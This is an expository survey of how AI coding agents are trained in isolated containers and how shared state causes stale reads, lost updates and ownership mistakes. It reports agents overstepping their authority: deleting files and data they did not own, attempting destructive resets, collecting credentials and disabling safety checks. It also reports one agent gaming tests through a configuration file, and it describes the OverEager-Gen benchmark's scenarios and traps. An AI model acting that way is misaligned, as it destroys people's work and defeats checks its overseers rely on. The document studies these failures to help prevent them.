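# Shared state and other actors in the training of AI agents

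## How single-agent training environments work and what they assume

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software, called the harness, that gives it tools, files and instructions and returns the output of each command it issues. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that received good grades more likely. The training environment consists of the task, the grading procedure and the computer setting in which the model works. Environments for programming tasks usually contain one agent, which gets a private copy of a software project, changes it and receives a grade, after which the system discards the copy.

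Software teams usually work in shared environments. A team may keep its code in one repository and its test data in one database, run automated jobs overnight, and leave unfinished edits in a folder over the weekend. *Shared state* consists of the files, branches, databases and services that more than one person or program reads or changes. *Other actors* are the people, agents and automated processes that act on the same state as the agent. An agent trained alone in a private copy brings to a shared environment the habits that its training rewarded or left unpunished, and some of those habits can destroy other people's work.

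### One rollout, from image to grade

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task, from the starting state to the grade. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service on which Amazon runs rollouts. Each coding task there consists of an issue (such as a bug report), a repository at a fixed version, a set of tests, and an image, which is a stored snapshot of all the files and programs the project needs.

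The rollout begins when the system starts a container from the image. A container, also called a sandbox, is an isolated, disposable copy of a computer's files and programs. Starting one need not mean copying everything. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek does it. The platform stacks read-only layers, with the operating system at the bottom, the task's repository above that and the agent's tools on top, then adds one writable layer over them. Every edit goes into the writable layer. When the agent deletes a file in a lower layer, the filesystem only records in the writable layer that the file should be hidden. The original stays unchanged for the next attempt.

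The model then writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next one. The model might, for example, list a directory, open a file, change three lines, run the project's tests and read the error. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this kind of training, reports tens to hundreds of such calls per episode. Edits, newly installed packages and running services all persist from one call to the next. On DeepSeek's platform, the median container lasted 17.4 minutes, and one in a hundred lasted more than three hours. In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, containers sat idle for 74–91% of their lifetime while the model produced its next action.

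When the model submits its work, a program called the verifier, often a set of hidden tests, grades the rollout. The usual rule, as in *SWE-World* (2026), is that the reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise. In the *Rufus-Air* set-up, the environment uploads the tests only after the agent has stopped and runs them on the container as the agent left it. Amazon's trainer instead extracts a patch, the list of lines that the agent added and removed relative to the starting version, applies it in a second container fresh from the same image, and runs the tests there. It also removes test-configuration files from the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to get round the tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026) hides the repository's history while the agent works, presumably because the history could reveal the fix. After grading, the trainer deletes the containers.

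When an environment copies only the agent's patch to the grading container, the agent's other actions can't affect its reward. The agent could wipe a database or kill a running service and still get a grade of 1 if the patch is correct. When the tests run on the environment's final state instead, damage lowers the reward only if it makes a test fail.

### Git terms and a running example

Nearly all these repositories use git, a program that records the history of a project. A *commit* is a saved version of the whole project, linked to the version before it. A *branch* is a named line of commits, which lets two people work on separate versions of the project at the same time. The *working tree* is the set of project files on disk that a programmer edits, and an *uncommitted change* is an edit to those files that hasn't been saved in a commit. To *push* is to send commits to a copy of the repository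 on a server, where colleagues can fetch them. To *merge* is to combine the changes on two branches into one version.

Git can restore almost anything that was committed, but it usually has no copy of uncommitted edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's coding models, points out that ordinary instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous commands, and gives several examples. `git reset --hard` returns the project's files to a commit and discards uncommitted changes to them. `git clean -xfd` deletes files and folders that Git does not track. A forced push replaces a branch on the server with the sender's version, even if that removes a colleague's commits from the branch.

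Suppose an agent working in a container has to fix a bug in an online shop that shows the wrong tax on orders with a discount code. Its first attempt goes badly, so it runs `git reset --hard` and starts over. Old rows in the container's test database interfere with its results, so it empties the orders table. The second attempt is right, the hidden tests pass, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the system deletes the container.

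Suppose the agent has the same task on a shared development machine. A colleague has spent the morning reworking the checkout page in the same working tree and hasn't committed anything. The project's settings point to the team's staging database, a shared stand-in for the live system where everyone tests changes before release. If the agent issues the same commands in the same order, the reset erases the colleague's work, and the empty table leaves the rest of the team with no orders to test on. The tax fix is still correct, and the same hidden tests would again give it a 1.

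### The transition function with and without a colleague

Reinforcement learning has a standard notation for this difference. In it, s is the state of the environment at one moment (every file, running process and database row), a is the agent's action, and s′ is the state that follows. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such environments, gives the transition function for one agent as P(s′|s,a), the probability of reaching s′ when the agent does a in s. With several agents, the function takes all their actions at once. For the agent and one colleague, whose action is b, it becomes P(s′|s,a,b). Game theorists used this model, which they call a stochastic game, long before language models existed. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls it a Markov game.

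The agent does not choose b and often cannot see it. What it faces is an average over the things the colleague might do:

P_agent(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π(b|s) · P(s′|s,a,b)

Here π(b|s) is the probability that the colleague does b in state s. If the colleague always does nothing, as a private container guarantees, only one term of the sum remains and the formula reduces to the single-agent case. If the colleague acts but π stays fixed, the agent can in principle treat the colleague's actions as noise and learn their average effect. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the subject, explains that other actors' policies often change, so the function the agent faces keeps shifting even when the environment's underlying rules do not. For example, a colleague who stops editing on Friday, or who sees the agent's change and starts working around it, changes P_agent without changing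 how git or the database works.

In a private container, what the agent read ten minutes ago is still true unless one of its own commands changed it, so the agent can safely work from memory. If another actor can also write to a file, the file may have changed since the agent read it, which can cause errors that database engineers have long had names and checks for.

### Three assumptions

Single-agent environments assume that nobody else writes to the state, that the agent may change anything in it, and that any damage disappears at reset, when the system discards the container and starts the next rollout from the stored image.

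The assumption that only the agent changes the environment is so common that researchers state it in passing. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), which trains models for environments that change while the model thinks, observes that conventional training keeps the environment still until the next action arrives, and treats coding as a case where this is natural. That is accurate for a container but wrong for a shared repository, and the idle time that Yan and colleagues measured suggests the error is large. If the model's deliberation fills most of a session, most of a colleague's edits will land between the agent's actions, while the agent is working from an outdated view of the files. The survey by Li and colleagues lists 20 code environments, from SWE-bench to Terminal-Bench, and marks every one as not multi-agent. The list mixes environments for testing with environments for training,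 and the column counts agents, so it might not register a scripted change to the files. Still, such a uniform result seems unlikely to be an accident.

Even inside a training cluster, engineers have to isolate an agent from other programs. In a live check at Amazon, a program from an unrelated workload ran commands inside other rollouts' containers. The same access to a grading container could have let it change that container's files and the reward. Every call to a container except health checks now requires that container's own token.

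Single-agent environments assume that the agent may change everything in its container, because designers put each file there for one task and nobody else will come back for it. On Amazon's service the model's code runs as root, the administrator account, which ordinary file permissions do not stop. A real development machine has many signs of who owns what, such as user accounts, recent edit times, branches with people's names on them, and configuration that somebody set up by hand. In a container these signs are missing or meaningless, so the agent gets no practice in reading them, and the verifier cannot reward it for leaving someone else's file alone.

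The container exists partly so that the agent can do damage without affecting anything outside it. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench tasks (real GitHub issues with real tests), warns that an agent free to use the command line "will explore dangerous commands", and keeps the container off the network so that the agent can neither look up answers nor cause harm. Reinforcement learning needs exploration, and a model that could never try a bad command would learn less about the good ones. But the agent is not penalized for damage inside the container. A rollout that deletes half the disk and rebuilds it gets the same reward of 1 as a rollout that changes only the faulty function.

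This training does not necessarily teach agents to be destructive, and it may leave intact any caution a model learned from human writing about software or from separate safety training. But the reward does not distinguish destructive actions from careful ones, so it favours a reset or a deletion when that is the quickest way past an obstacle.

### Why designers chose them

Repeatable grading is the strongest reason to give each attempt its own container. Amazon's trainer uses a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others. Li and colleagues define an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a small constant. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely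 if it is negative. Suppose eight attempts share one database, and three of them write a correct fix. Each of the three should get an advantage of about +1.29. But if another attempt has emptied a table that the third one's tests rely on, only two pass, and the third gets about −0.58. The algorithm then trains the model away from a correct solution. Running the eight attempts in private containers built from the same image prevents this.

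Grades vary even when environments are isolated. Yan and colleagues found that 15 of 500 reference patches, the known correct solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks, received different verdicts under different execution conditions, 11 of them when outgoing network traffic was blocked. Before training, their system therefore checks that each task's reference patch passes and an empty patch fails. For two tasks the empty patch passed. They also found that `git reset` and `git clean` do not restore an environment after use, because graders alter installed packages, home directories, running processes and even the time zone, which git does not track. To reuse grading containers, their system records a baseline and compares each container against it. The comparison led to a fresh container in 8 of 64,199 checks on SWE-bench Verified and in 23.7% of checks on another collection, SWE-Gym. A colleague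 who edits files mid-task would add another source of variation.

Running many environments in parallel is also easier when they share nothing. Isolated copies can run at the same time and in any order, and the system can kill and replace a stuck one without coordinating with the others. Amazon's service created 3.1 million containers for 122 training runs in two weeks. A single DeepSeek job can request 32,000, and one unit of the platform has held over 380,000 at once. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows a coding agent's training curve across roughly 120,000 environments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes "disposable task environments" and lists concurrency, variety of environments and speed as the requirements that shaped them.

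Isolation is also fairly cheap at this scale. Yan and colleagues estimate that, at list prices, containers cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the graphics processors in the same runs. Because a container is mostly idle while it waits for the model, DeepSeek can run at least 3,200 of them on one machine. The burden is greater for smaller laboratories because stored images take up a lot of disk space and are slow to prepare. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) offers a way to replace containers that uses about 5% of the disk space and a quarter of the preparation time. It still gives every task its own isolated workspace, and nobody in this literature proposes to save money by letting rollouts share one.

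The survey by Li and colleagues adds good reasons for not training agents on real systems. Doing so is expensive and dangerous, it can compromise privacy, and the real world can't be rerun from the same starting point. A staging database that thousands of half-trained agents could write to would quickly become useless to them and to everyone else.

### Codex, a product with the same isolation

An agent can still work in a container after training ends. When it launched, OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent for paying customers, had nearly the same layout as a training rollout. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes codex-1, the first model behind Codex, which the company trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. It also describes the cloud container in which each agent worked without internet access.

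OpenAI's product documentation, *Cloud environments*, describes how Codex runs a task. Codex creates a container and copies in the user's repository at a chosen branch or commit. It runs a setup script with internet access to install what the project needs, then applies the user's network settings, which leave the agent offline by default. The setup script can use passwords and keys that the user has stored as secrets, but the system removes them before the agent starts. The agent then runs commands in a loop, editing and testing code. When it finishes, it presents its answer and a diff, the list of changed lines. The user can turn the diff into a pull request, which lets others review the changes before they are merged. The output is still a patch, but the user, not a verifier, checks it.

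In the tax example, this arrangement protects the colleague's edits and the staging database. The edits exist only on the shared machine's disk, so they are absent from Codex's copy and the agent cannot erase them. The agent cannot reach the database because it has no network access. However, it also cannot know that the checkout page is being rewritten, and its fix may conflict with that work when somebody merges the two. OpenAI lists harms that the container prevents, including accidental destruction of data in a remote database and, had Codex run on a user's own computer, of local files. OpenAI also deliberately trained codex-1 on containers in unexpected states, and the share of synthetic test cases in which the agent correctly stated that it could not complete the task rose from 0.15 to 0.85. The examples OpenAI gives, a missing file or the wrong repository, are conditions already in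 place when the agent starts.

Codex is now somewhat less isolated. Business and Enterprise users share the cached container state that Codex keeps for up to 12 hours to speed up new tasks, so when one person clears the cache, it affects the others. OpenAI also lets users choose which sites the agent may reach in each project. Users asked for this because an agent may need to install a dependency that they forgot. The cloud container is still "effectively its own computer", as OpenAI puts it, but Codex also runs locally, where it works in the user's own files. By default, the local sandbox confines edits to the current workspace. This protects the rest of the disk, but the agent can still alter the working tree, including any uncommitted changes. During training, OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. This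 does not prove that training in isolation was the cause, but a reward that does not penalize resets could well produce this behavior.

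## Stale reads, lost updates and the checks that catch them

An agent works in a cycle: it reads part of the environment, generates a plan, and writes a change based on that plan. Khan (2026) builds a formal model from these three phases in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. Generating the plan takes the language model seconds to minutes, and the environment can change during that time. The harness adds whatever the agent reads to the model's context, the text the model works from, where it stays unchanged. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these accumulated readings the agent's view. If a value changes after the agent has read it, the agent keeps using the old value as if it were current until it rereads the value or receives a message about the change.

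### Four errors on one timeline

Suppose the agent is fixing the discount tax bug on the shared development machine while a colleague works there too. Each row of the table shows one thing that can go wrong, with time running from left to right.

| Error | 10:00, agent reads | 10:15, colleague acts | 10:30, agent writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale read | `discount()` returns a percentage | Makes `discount()` return an amount in cents | A tax formula, in another file, that expects a percentage | The tax is wrong |
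| Lost update | All of `checkout.py` | Adds shipping costs to `checkout.py` | All of `checkout.py`, from the 10:00 copy plus the tax fix | The shipping costs disappear |
| Write skew | Card and invoice payment are both on | Sees the same, turns invoice payment off | Turns card payment off | Nobody can pay |
| Time-of-check-to-time-of-use | No order uses the code SPRING | Places a test order with SPRING | Deletes SPRING | An order refers to a missing code |

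In a *stale read*, the agent acts on information that another actor has changed since the agent read it. In a *lost update*, one actor erases another's change by writing back an older version. In *write skew*, two actors each make a change that is valid given what that actor had read, but the changes together break a rule (here, that at least one payment method stays on). Neither actor overwrites the other's change. In a *time-of-check-to-time-of-use* error, the agent checks that an action is safe but carries it out after the condition has stopped holding. This is also a stale read, but the separate name is useful because the outdated fact was the agent's whole justification for the action, which may be a deletion.

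A lost update destroys another actor's work, and it can happen without any error message. *S-Bus* (2026) states that it occurs exactly when two agents read the same version and both write based on it, without reading again after the first write. Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test.

Lyu and colleagues recorded a subtler case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines running software that manages containers. A faulty release had left several services on a broken image. Agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to create a canary for one of the services, using whatever image that service was running. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of real traffic. A listed the affected services before the canary existed. B read the image 4.5 seconds into the run and created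 the canary at 6.1 seconds, and A repaired the original at 8.2 seconds. A listed the canary in its closing check but judged it to be outside its task. Both agents reported success, and the canary stayed on the broken image.

If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up on the good image. In database theory, a concurrent run is *serializable* if its outcome matches that of running the same transactions one after another in some order. This run was not serializable, because its outcome matches neither order. The two agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule giving each agent its own files or services would not have helped.

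### Why long tasks raise the risk

Suppose other actors change something the agent relies on r times per hour on average, and that the changes arrive independently of one another. The chance that no change arrives in T hours is exp(−rT), so the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−rT)

At r = 0.2, or one relevant change every five hours, P is about 1.7% for a five-minute task and 80% for an eight-hour one. The median container on DeepSeek's training platform lasted 17.4 minutes, which gives a P of 5.6%.

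The rate of 0.2 is illustrative. Khan's test sessions produced stale values at rates of 1%, 35% and 100% on three workloads, but Khan engineered the two extremes and treats finding such errors in production records as an open research question. The formula also assumes that changes are independent, but people edit in bursts. At the same average rate, bursts leave more quiet stretches, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one change. When a change does occur, several more probably occur with it.

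T is the time between reading a fact and acting on it, so rereading a file just before editing it helps a lot, but it shortens T only for that file. The rate r grows with the amount the agent relies on, and coding agents search whole repositories. An agent that depends on four times as many equally busy files faces r = 0.8, which gives a 6.4% chance that at least one of them changes within five minutes and a more than 99% chance within eight hours. A high enough rate makes even very short gaps risky. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) ran scripted agents against a PostgreSQL database while up to sixteen other programs, each making 20 changes a second, wrote to it at random times. With only 0.3 seconds between an agent's read and its write, another program wrote in between on as many as 79% of attempts.

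### Locks, optimistic control and snapshots

Databases have had remedies for stale reads and lost updates for decades, but their designers had in mind transactions that take milliseconds. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that should take effect as a unit.

The oldest remedy is locking. Under two-phase locking, a transaction takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it writes, and keeps them all until it finishes. Other transactions can read an object under a shared lock but must wait to change it. If an agent read half the repository and then thought for ten minutes, the colleague couldn't save changes to any of those files in the meantime. Two agents may also deadlock, each waiting for a lock that the other holds. On ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues built so that agents would collide, locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents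 finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have working one after another. Khan found that locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Optimistic concurrency control, which H. T. Kung and John Robinson proposed in 1981, uses no locks. Each transaction records what it reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer. Just before finishing, it checks whether another transaction has changed anything it read. If so, it discards its work and starts again; otherwise it applies the buffered writes. Retrying a bank transfer takes little work, but an agent that retries must run the model through the whole task again. By the formula above, an eight-hour task at r = 0.2 passes the final check about one time in five. If each retry takes as long as the first attempt, the agent needs five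 attempts on average, or forty hours of work. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, optimistic agents aborted 0.95 times per trial, ran at 0.93 times the speed of agents taking turns and used 1.83 times the tokens. Uncoordinated agents were fast but passed only 13% of trials.

Snapshot isolation, which Hal Berenson and colleagues defined in 1995, lets each transaction read the database as it stood when the transaction began. The database refuses a write if another transaction has changed the same row since then. This prevents lost updates but not write skew, where the transactions change different rows, as the agent and the colleague do in the payment example. A snapshot also doesn't keep an agent's information current, and Khan shows that snapshot isolation fails to prevent writes based on stale values unless the system checks that what the agent read hasn't changed. Serializable snapshot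 isolation, a stricter version, adds a similar check.

Khan found that this stricter version's only measurable overhead was about 8% more tokens on one workload, far below what Lyu and colleagues measured for optimistic control. Part of the difference is probably that a conflict in Khan's setup discards only a single read, generation and write, whereas Lyu and colleagues restarted whole tasks, on workloads they had chosen for their conflicts. The overhead seems small when the check covers one step but prohibitive when it covers a long session.

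Lyu and colleagues raise a further objection to all of these methods. Optimistic control needs a place to hold unfinished writes, and locking needs a way to undo writes when it breaks a deadlock. A running cluster or an outside company's service offers neither, because a command takes effect as soon as the agent issues it. Lyu and colleagues' system lets agents write immediately, notifies an agent when somebody changes a value it has read, and lets the agent judge whether its plan still holds. It ran 1.4 times as fast as agents taking turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens, and its correctness was within 5% of theirs. But correctness depends on the model's judgment, and a low-cost model misjudged whether a notification mattered in 5% of trials.

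### The read-before-write check in coding harnesses

Coding harnesses use a small version of optimistic control. The harness records which files the agent has read and refuses an edit if the agent never read the file or if the file has changed since. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a strict form, in which the harness rejects an overwrite unless the agent has read the entire file and nothing else has modified it since. When the agent writes the file, the harness updates the record, so the agent can keep editing without reading the file again.

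Harnesses detect the outside modification in different ways. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) stores the time of each read and rejects an edit if the file has changed since. The one in *Orchestral AI* (2026) compares hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, so saving a file without changing it need not trigger the check. Its error message gives the times of the last read and the modification and tells the model to reread the file and retry, so a conflict adds one read instead of making the whole task fail.

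In the table's second row, this kind of check stops the agent at 10:30. The agent rereads `checkout.py`, finds the shipping costs and adds its tax fix around them. An agent training alone in a container has few chances to practise this.

A check that rejects a write after any change to the file also blocks safe edits, because most changes to a file don't matter to most edits. Zheng and colleagues measured this for infrastructure operations, such as promoting a data snapshot to live use. In one case, an agent has read that the snapshot passed validation and is at version 17. Somebody then adds an audit note, which makes it version 18 but leaves it just as fit to promote. A version check blocks the promotion, while a condition check, which tests whether the snapshot has still passed validation, allows it. Across 1,600 harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% and the condition check blocked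 none. Neither allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared. The researchers chose the mixture of harmless and harmful changes, so the 80% doesn't measure how often a real team would have this problem. They then added five hazards outside the declared conditions, such as an approval that expires. The condition check allowed all five, while the version check blocked the three that altered the row itself.

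Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has moved in the same direction. Its edit tool replaces one exact piece of text with another. Before version 2.1.208, it refused any edit to a file that had changed on disk since the agent read it. Since then it has allowed the edit if the old text still appears exactly and unambiguously in the current file and the harness can read the file without asking the user. The result includes a note that the file contains other changes, so that the model reads it again before making edits that depend on them. This is in effect a condition check that covers only the text being replaced. It protects the colleague's shipping costs, because the tool inserts the tax fix into the current file rather than the 10:00 copy, but it doesn't check whether the fix still makes sense alongside them.

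The harness also has to record which version the model read. Zheng and colleagues compared checks that used a version number stored by the software with checks that used one the model wrote into its request. Checks using the stored number allowed no unsafe writes on the declared conditions, while checks using the model's number allowed them in 4.9% of decisions. Most of these unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini, a small model. In 43.7% of its proposals, it gave a different version number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, and the write went through.

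An agent's response to a refused write depends heavily on the message it receives. The same researchers tested four small open models by blocking writes that no retry could make safe. When the message reported only that the version had changed, and came with a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried 48.2% of the time. Adding the current data reduced this to 26.6%. A message that a precondition had failed, again with the current data, reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the failed condition reduced it to 1.6%. Larger models may need less help, but "file modified, read it again" is closer to the vaguer messages, because the model has to work out what changed and whether its plan still works.

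### What a per-file check misses

The most obvious gap is the shell. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which the agent has one tool for editing files and another for running any command. The agent can bypass the edit tool by rewriting `checkout.py` with a short script, or by changing every file in a folder with `sed`, a program that edits text by pattern. A harness cannot always tell in advance which files a command will change. Claude Code counts simple viewing commands such as `cat` and `head` as reads, but Anthropic's documentation describes the check itself as part of the edit tool.

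Some instructions make stale reads harder to catch. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes money-saving rules that offer `sed` and `patch` as alternatives to the built-in edit tool and tell the agent to read each file only once per session unless someone has modified it. The exception is sensible, but an agent that doesn't reread a file will learn of a modification only if the harness reports it, and a check built into the edit tool doesn't run when the agent edits with `sed`.

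The check also misses changes to anything the agent relied on but isn't writing to. In the table's first row, nobody touched the file that the agent edits at 10:30, so the check passes even though the formula is wrong. Write skew and the Kubernetes agents' updates pass for the same reason. Two programmers can also make changes that work separately but fail together. In an example from *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026), one programmer adds a cache of prices and the other adds a bulk update that bypasses it.

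A harness could record every file the agent has read and check before each write whether any of them has changed. If the agent has searched the whole repository, though, any edit by anyone would block its next write, and most of those blocks would be false alarms of the kind that Zheng and colleagues counted. It would be better to check only the facts that a particular edit depends on, but somebody has to list them, and an incomplete list lets hazards through, as happened with the condition check.

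Even with a perfect warning, the agent has to resolve the conflict. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), a simulated user changed relevant code in the middle of a repair, which lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. Control runs suggest that the models had more trouble reconciling the user's code with the task than handling the fact that a file had changed.

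### Checking and acting in one step

Security researchers have long studied time-of-check-to-time-of-use errors because an attacker can exploit the gap between the check and the use. In a shared environment, a colleague or a nightly job can cause the same failure with no bad intent. Lilienthal and Hong's definition in *Mind the Gap* (2025) covers both cases. They reviewed 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from an existing benchmark by hand and marked 56 in which one tool call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged.

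Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans barely helped. The number of plans with a gap fell from 55 of 66 to 53. An automatic monitor, which judged pairs of tools from their descriptions, found only 14% of the gaps in the agent's own plans. Fusing two calls into one worked much better at narrowing the gap. The average interval fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 because the model no longer generates text between the calls. With all three measures together, the share of executed runs containing a gap fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% seems inconsistent with 55 of 66 plans having a gap, unless it counts only the runs the monitor flagged. A monitor that finds 14% of the gaps would flag about that many. The study counts opportunities for an error, not errors that occurred.

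Even if a program checks a row just before writing to it, another program can change the row in between. Zheng and colleagues tested a program that reads the row, checks it, and then writes unconditionally. When they timed another program's change to land between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. With randomly timed changes, at most 0.2% were. A quick check just before acting therefore protects well against accidental conflicts but does little against a change that lands between the check and the action.

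Permissions can also go stale. When the test program checked authorization with a separate service and then wrote, 9.1% of writes in the deliberately timed runs were unsafe because the permission was revoked between the check and the write. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveys 39 papers and identifies four recurring root causes, one of which is this practice of checking authorization once and then trusting it indefinitely.

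The database can close the gap between check and write by making the check part of the write, so that the update applies only if the row still meets the conditions. This works for conditions on the row itself, but conditions that depend on another table are harder. Zheng and colleagues tested one such case, in which a file may be deleted only if no references to it remain. When the program checked only the file's own row, it deleted the file in all 100 trials although a reference existed. When the deletion command also searched for references, it caught every reference already saved, but still deleted the file in all 100 trials in which another program was in the middle of adding one. When both programs first had to lock the file's row, there were no wrong deletions, and the median time rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The program held the lock only for the check and the write, after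 the planning was over, which avoids most of the delay that locks cause for agents. This works only because the program that adds references takes the lock too. A colleague's text editor takes no such lock, so in a shared working tree the harness can only keep the time between its check and its write as short as possible.

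## Telling one's own files and data from other people's

A coding harness can reject an edit because a file has changed, but that check doesn't establish whose file it is or whether the agent should touch it at all. Before an agent deletes, resets or overwrites something, it has to work out who made it, who uses it, and whether the task covers it. One answer doesn't settle the others. An agent may have started a test server that a colleague now relies on. A user may ask the agent to delete a branch that someone else made, and the agent may do so if that decision is the user's to make. Authorisation comes from the task, but who made something and who uses it still matter, mainly because users rarely spell out what a task excludes.

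Suppose there is a probability p that somebody still needs the thing, that losing it would cost them L, and that asking first costs c. Deleting without asking makes sense only if

pL < c

If deleting a file would lose a colleague four hours of work and asking first takes two minutes, an agent should delete without asking only when the chance that the file is the colleague's is below 1/120. The agent therefore needs to be more than 99% sure that the file is its own. In a training container the expected loss is zero, so deleting always takes less time than asking.

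### Evidence of ownership

Git history can help identify who changed a file. `git log` lists the author and date of each commit, and `git blame` gives the last person to change each line. But git takes the author's name from a setting on the machine, and an agent that works in a user's account usually commits under that user's name, so the history may not separate the agent's commits from the user's. Anyone who reformats a file also becomes the last author of most of its lines. The biggest gap is uncommitted edits, which have no recorded author. `git status` lists the files that have changed since the last commit, but not who changed them. Database rows and running services have no git history.

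If a file was last modified before the agent's session began, the agent almost certainly didn't write its contents. A later modification time is much weaker evidence that the agent did, because a colleague may have edited the file during the session. Git also updates the modification time when it rewrites a file, for example when somebody switches branches. A file that nobody has touched for a year may look abandoned but be a good backup.

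Names such as `maria/checkout`, `tmp` or `staging` reflect what someone had in mind when choosing them, but nobody has to keep them accurate. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this problem in which a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder holds two project files, two junk files and `.env.old`, which looks like a leftover but is the only copy of the production system's credentials. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

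The agent's own log, the record of every command it has issued, is the best evidence of what it made. In the tax example, `git status` would list changes to both the tax code and the checkout page. If the log contains edits only to the tax code, the checkout changes must be someone else's, and the agent can reverse its own edits instead of resetting everything. But one build command can create hundreds of files whose names don't appear in the log, and in a long session the harness may replace the early part of the log with a summary. A file the agent created may also contain a colleague's later work.

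A cautious agent would delete only files and data that its log shows it created and that nobody has changed since, and would ask about the rest. Caution can also cause failures, as when the Kubernetes agent judged an unfamiliar canary to be outside its task and left it running on the broken image.

### The OverEager-Gen benchmark

Qu and colleagues released the tidy-up test in May 2026 as part of OverEager-Gen, a system for generating such scenarios. They call an action overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place on a list of sensitive ones, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. Each scenario has a user request, starting files, a check that the task is done, and several traps. A trap is a fixed rule that checks the record of the run for an overeager action, such as deleting `.env.old`. One triggered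 trap makes the run overeager, even if the agent completed the task. In the tidy-up test, the completion check passed because the junk was gone.

The researchers started from 101 scenarios designed by experts and generated five variants of each. The variants differ in the style of the request, the arrangement of the files, the number of distracting steps, the choice of traps, and how clearly the request marks the boundary. A program then checked that each scenario was well formed, that an agent could reach every trap, and that an agent could finish the task without triggering any. It also ran a cautious, a moderate and an overeager script on each scenario. If T is the set of traps that a script triggers, the scenario had to satisfy

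T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), with T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager)

In one clean-up scenario, the cautious script removed only temporary files and triggered no traps. The moderate script deleted an old database script from a folder called `legacy` and triggered one, while the overeager script deleted that folder and another and triggered two. This check ensures that a scenario can distinguish careful from careless behaviour, but not that the researchers drew the boundary where a reasonable user would. The process rejected only five of 505 candidates, and all five were duplicates.

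Four agent products ran the 500 remaining scenarios: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. The tests covered 15 combinations of these products with six models, for about 7,500 runs. A recorder logged shell commands, the agents' internal tool calls, and the state of the files before and after each run. Three of the models ran in all four products, and the table gives the share of their runs that were overeager.

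| Agent product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to permission policies, since OpenHands stops to ask whether it should continue, while the other products continue by default. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, so asking doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much. However, its rates of overstepping leave out runs that exceeded the time limit.

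These rates cover more than deletion, because the scenarios also test whether agents collect credentials, switch off safety checks or ignore software licences. In a repeat run that broke the results down by type, OpenHands was overeager in 2.3% of all runs but in 20% of the clean-up scenarios, and Gemini CLI in 12.9% and 36%. A low overall rate can therefore hide a serious problem with tasks in which an agent must decide what to delete. The automatic scoring is also somewhat too strict. Two people reviewed 50 runs, confirmed 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged, and found no overeager run that the rules had missed. Most of the false alarms came from a faulty rule in the scenarios on time-of-check-to-time-of-use errors.

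### What a written statement of scope changes

In a separate experiment, Qu and colleagues prepared two versions of each of 76 scenarios, differing only in whether the request included a block headed "Scope of consent". Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was overeager in none of the scenarios with the block and in 13 of 76 (17.1%) without it. Removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

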